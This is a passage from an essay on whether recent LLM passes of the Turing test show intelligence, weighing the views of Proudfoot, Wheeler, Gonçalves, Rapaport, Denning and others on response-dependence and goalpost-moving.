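Ben Bergen, who ran the San Diego trials with Cameron Jones, says in UC San Diego's account of the study that the test is "increasingly" measuring humanlikeness rather than intelligence, because AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people can.

His own results support this view. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without improving its reasoning about logic or chess, so the win rate must measure something besides reasoning.

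For most of the test's history, more capable machines also seemed more human. But once models knew more than the people questioning them, to pass they had to hide some of their ability.

The score must partly measure how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person typing to a stranger, so "humanlikeness" is not quite the right word for it. Interrogators usually picked GPT-4.5, with its persona, as the human over the real person, and a machine cannot be more like a human than a human is. The interrogator's idea of a person also changes. An article in Communications of the ACM reports that players now expect models to do well, so they are more likely to mistake a real human for a human-sounding model.

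Seeming human also takes some intelligence. To make a mistake that a teenager would make, a model has to follow the question and have some idea of what teenagers know. Jones told the same magazine that the test could show a "flexible social intelligence", for example in a chatbot that serves customers. He finds it hard to say whether the test can detect more general intelligence, because people understand so little about what intelligence is, even in humans.

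Sarah Dillon, a professor of English, says in Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* that a pass proves only that a machine can imitate some of a human's intellectual operations. How much that shows depends on the operation, because a machine that can imitate adding any numbers the interrogator chooses is actually adding, while a machine can imitate grief without feeling it.

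### Intelligence in the eye of the interrogator

Bergen and Dillon treat the interrogator's opinion as a measurement that may or may not reflect intelligence, while Proudfoot treats it as part of what makes a machine intelligent. She bases this on the last section of Turing's 1948 report, "Intelligence as an emotional concept", where he introduced the chess trial and said that judgements of intelligence depend partly on the person judging.

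Proudfoot takes this to mean that intelligence is response-dependent: whether something is intelligent depends partly on how suitable observers respond to it. Philosophers often use colour as an example of response-dependence. According to one theory, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions.

Proudfoot's formula for intelligence replaces the normal conditions with Turing's game. Under it, a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator who plays an unrestricted game against it in the actual world. The word "average" excludes experts on machines, and "in the actual world" excludes Block's table, which nobody could build. In a footnote to her 2013 paper, she adds that the machine must deceive the interrogator at least as often as a man does when posing as a woman. Passing is sufficient for thinking but not necessary, because Turing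 allowed that a thinking machine might lose.

Proudfoot argues that this explains why the game measures interrogators' mistakes, an odd choice for a behaviourist. Behaviour is also a property of the machine alone, and Turing had written that such properties are not enough to settle whether people find something intelligent.

Proudfoot cites the 1952 broadcast against Moor's inductive reading. In it, Newman said that, as he understood the test, nobody was allowed to "go behind the scenes" and criticise the machine's method, and Turing accepted this. Turing also remarked that when people can see cause and effect at work in the brain, they regard it as "unimaginative donkey-work", not thinking. Proudfoot concludes that, for Turing, no inner process amounts to thinking.

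Turing's remark about donkey-work is weaker evidence than she suggests, because it describes how people react when they understand a mechanism. He then said only that one "might be tempted" to define thinking as the mental processes people do not understand. Moor could accept the remark as a warning about biased judges.

Turing's remarks about originality give Proudfoot better support. The physicist Douglas Hartree had revived Lovelace's objection that computers only follow orders. Turing said in his 1951 talk that if a program led a machine to do something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated it. He compared this to a teacher's pleasure when a pupil does something that nobody taught him. Here, too, Turing answered a question about the machine by describing how an observer responds to it. He did not count every surprise, since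 he admitted that machines often surprised him only because he had carelessly worked out what they would do.

Proudfoot's formula has an awkward consequence for the recent trials. If men posing as women were to deceive interrogators in 45 per cent of games, GPT-4.5 would meet her condition with its persona prompt but not without it. She could reply that the model with its prompt is a different system from the model alone. It would still be strange if an instruction to be shy and use slang determined whether a system qualified as intelligent.

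Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, agrees that Turing's view of intelligence was response-dependent, but thinks Proudfoot attributes the wrong version to Turing. On what Wheeler calls the transparency model, being red is just looking red to the right people in the right conditions. On the reference-fixing model, people's responses only pick out examples, and an underlying nature shared by those examples determines what else is of the same kind. People first identified water by how it looks, feels and tastes, but it turned out to be H₂O, so a liquid that only seemed like water would not be water.

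Proudfoot says it would be anachronistic to ask which version Turing held. Wheeler replies that Proudfoot has already chosen transparency, because she denies that a machine's inner computation is evidence of intelligence, and only the transparency model implies this. The transparency model may also make the account circular, because judging a conversation requires intelligence, so the account explains intelligence in terms of intelligent judgements. A sensation of red can help to explain what red is without this problem, because an observer does not have to be red to have the sensation.

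Wheeler also thinks the transparency model gives the wrong reason why experts can be mistaken. Turing evidently believed that an expert who refuses to call any machine intelligent is wrong. On the transparency model, she is wrong only because she disagrees with people who know less. On the reference-fixing model, she can be wrong about the machine's underlying nature, which for Wheeler would be some way of organising computation rather than a particular material.

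If Wheeler is right, a machine that passes counts as intelligent provisionally, and people can withdraw the verdict if they later find that it works in the wrong way. This is a sensible response to the technician who opens the machine, but it makes Wheeler's reading hard to distinguish in practice from Moor's. Wheeler argues that his own reading better explains why the game has an interrogator. His reading also leaves the status of language models undecided. Nobody yet knows what organisation makes people intelligent, so we can't say whether a model that passes shares it or only resembles an intelligent thing, as fool's gold resembles gold.

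### Whether Turing meant people to run the test

Gonçalves argues that people who score these games have misunderstood Turing's purpose. He reads the imitation game as a thought experiment, designed to answer critics and persuade readers that computers could be more than fast calculators.

Gonçalves compares Turing's game with the physicist Ernst Mach's account of how thought experiments work. Mach's example is a stone dropped from greater and greater heights. Nothing suggests that it would stop falling at some height, so even the moon must tend to fall towards the earth. Gonçalves thinks Turing varied his game in a similar way, first changing the players and then giving the machine more storage and speed. These changes lead the reader from a man who imitates a woman to a machine that imitates a person. Turing did not say how many interrogators to use, which anyone planning a trial would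 need to know.

The recollections of Robin Gandy, Turing's friend and former student, fit this reading. He said Turing intended the paper more as propaganda than as a contribution to philosophy, wrote it quickly, and read passages aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle.

The main difficulty for Gonçalves's reading is that Turing wrote of waiting for the end of the century and then "doing the experiment described", and asked what people should do in the meantime "if the experiment is to be successful".

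In his later defence of the test, Gonçalves interprets "doing the experiment" as building a learning machine that can answer unrestricted questions as a chosen type of human would, as if it were playing one of the games. Building such a machine was part of Turing's plan, since he turned straight to the question of how to teach one. But the phrase refers back to his forecast, which specifies an average interrogator, five minutes and 70 per cent, and checking that percentage requires playing some games and counting the results. Turing had also written in 1948 that he had tried a version of the chess trial, and in 1952 he gave rules for a jury.

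The computer scientist Aaron Sloman goes further than Gonçalves. He holds that Turing was making a prediction about technology, not proposing a test of intelligence. Proudfoot answers that Turing repeatedly called the game a "test" and also described it as a "criterion".

In 1950 no computer could play the imitation game, so it could serve only as a thought experiment, though Turing expected people to play it later. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether there are imaginable computers that would do well in the game. Real computers have now done well in recent trials with conversations of five and fifteen minutes, which answers his question for games of those lengths. More games cannot settle whether he was right to replace the original question.

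### Whether the result matters

Rapaport thinks the test was always about how people would react to a computer that seemed intelligent, not about what intelligence is. He compares the interrogators to the judges of a television cooking contest, who choose between the dishes in front of them. A judge who hates blue cheese may reject a good dish, so the winner is not necessarily the best chef. Rapaport also borrows the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of an ant that crawls over sand and happens to trace a line that an observer interprets as a portrait of Winston Churchill.

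Rapaport thinks it matters more how people treat AI systems than what the systems are, because a user could be misled by one without ever wondering whether it was intelligent. When he searched Google for the actor David Alan Grier, the AI summary described an actor and comedian who was also a professor of science and technology policy at George Washington University. Rapaport was impressed until he found that two men share the name.

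His argument still depends on the nature of the machine, because he urges people to be sceptical partly on the grounds that language models lack much of what he thinks human intelligence requires. His list of eighteen requirements includes making plans, revising beliefs and caring about truth. Parts of the list are already out of date, as he expected. He wrote in January 2026 that there was no evidence that language models could make plans to carry out themselves, but agents built on them now complete long programming tasks on their own.

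Speakers at a 2025 Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper largely agreed that the test was "pretty meaningless, and always was", the science writer Philip Ball reports in The New World's *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*. Ball thinks Turing misjudged how little it takes for people to project minds onto things. The computer scientist Alan Kay made the point at the meeting with a marionette, whose gestures move the audience even though everyone knows it is made of wood.

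People's tendency to project minds onto machines is a good reason to distrust a friendly chat with a single machine, but it is a much weaker objection to the three-party game. An interrogator who sees minds everywhere will see one in both witnesses and still has to choose between them. ELIZA, Ball's example of a program that fooled people, lost most of its games in the San Diego trials.

In *Turing's Mistake* (2026), the computer scientist Peter Denning rejects Turing's assumptions that intelligence can exist without a body and that an imitation game can confirm that a machine has it. His publisher summarises the argument in *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*. Much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people cannot put it into words. A virtuoso violinist, for instance, cannot tell a pupil how to produce beautiful music. Computers can process only what has a physical encoding,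 and Denning holds that tacit knowledge cannot be encoded. He cites Cyc, a project that collected 25 million common-sense entries over 40 years without gathering enough to turn programs into experts.

Cyc is good evidence that people cannot write down common sense. It is much weaker evidence about machines that learn, because a model can learn a regularity from examples without anyone stating it. Denning himself expects neural networks to develop a tacit knowledge of their own, which people will not understand. If he is right, a computer can hold knowledge that nobody has put into words.

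Denning also predicts that language models will never reach the goal of the Turing test, which he describes as thought indistinguishable from human thought. People have already found it hard to distinguish the models' conversation from a human's in games of up to fifteen minutes, so his prediction now depends on the difference between conversation and thought. Denning adds that a robot could not grasp how a violinist feels while playing. Jefferson made the same objection in 1949, using the example of writing a sonnet.

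Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, objects to the kind of evidence Turing allowed. As Konigsberg describes it, Turing's proposal lets people set aside whether a machine really thinks once its outputs match a thinker's. He argues that this was a decision about what counts as evidence of intelligence, and that it has constrained AI research for seven decades. The criticism fits the common practice of scoring systems only on their answers, but it is less fair to Turing, who gave the last part of his paper to how people might build and educate a thinking machine.

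### Moving the goalposts or correcting a weak test

A defender of AI may suspect that so many people now dismiss the test because machines have started to pass it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* makes this complaint in its title, and remarks that GPT-4.5's pass in 2025 "barely made the news". Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, also notes that reports of passes have had relatively little effect, although nearly every AI textbook presents the test as important.

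The test once served as a public standard. Gonçalves quotes the novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which Arthur C. Clarke wrote that Turing had settled whether the computer HAL could think, and that HAL "could pass the Turing test with ease".

In 2024, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell published "The Turing Test and our shifting conceptions of intelligence" in Science. She told Communications of the ACM that people had taken the whole idea of the test "too literally", which suggests that she sees the shift as a correction. People can also change their conception of intelligence for bad reasons, as in the AI effect at its worst.

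Searle, Block, Shieber, and Hayes and Ford all criticised the test between 1980 and 1995, when programs were failing it badly, so none of them can have been reacting to a pass. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, an AI research centre at Cambridge, says that researchers had largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years earlier.

French accepted in 1990 that a machine that passed the test would be intelligent. Anyone who still holds that view must now either call the models intelligent or explain why their passes do not count. French could discount those passes because he meant a rigorous test full of subcognitive questions, and most interrogators in the recent trials made small talk. He published examples decades before the models existed, so insisting on such questions now would not be changing the standard to exclude them.

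The charge of changing the standard is fair against critics who treated open conversation as the sign of a mind until machines could manage it, and who now ask for something else without explaining what was wrong with conversation as a test. They could answer the charge by saying in advance what a machine would have to do to change their minds.

### How people now speak of machines

Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. In the 1930s, as Rapaport notes, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had said that the sentence "A machine thinks" seems somehow nonsensical, like asking whether the number 3 has a colour. A 1958 Merriam-Webster dictionary still described machines as unintelligent by definition.

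Rapaport divides Turing's forecast in two, because it mentioned both "the use of words" and "general educated opinion". He thinks the use of words has changed, since most people no longer find the idea of a thinking machine contradictory, and they ask language models for answers, advice and company. He thinks educated opinion is at best divided. These are reasonable impressions, based on his own observation and on other writers, not on a survey of how people talk.

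The change in everyday speech is also easy to overrate. A word in a product name can go unchallenged because nobody takes it as a serious claim. Few customers would object to OpenAI calling a version of GPT-5 "Thinking", just as few people object to "smartphone", though Rapaport points out that smartphones are not really smart.

Words sometimes change their meaning. Turing's 1950 paper distinguishes "human computers" from "digital computers", because a computer had until recently been a person who did calculations. In Rapaport's view, "think" could widen as "fly" did when it came to cover aeroplanes as well as birds. Turing expected something like this. In a letter of about June 1951 to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley, which Gonçalves prints, he wrote that a thinking machine would not be a man but "just be another species of the thinking genus". Chen and colleagues made a similar claim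 in Nature 75 years later, and readers of Daily Nous, including Maudlin, promptly disagreed.
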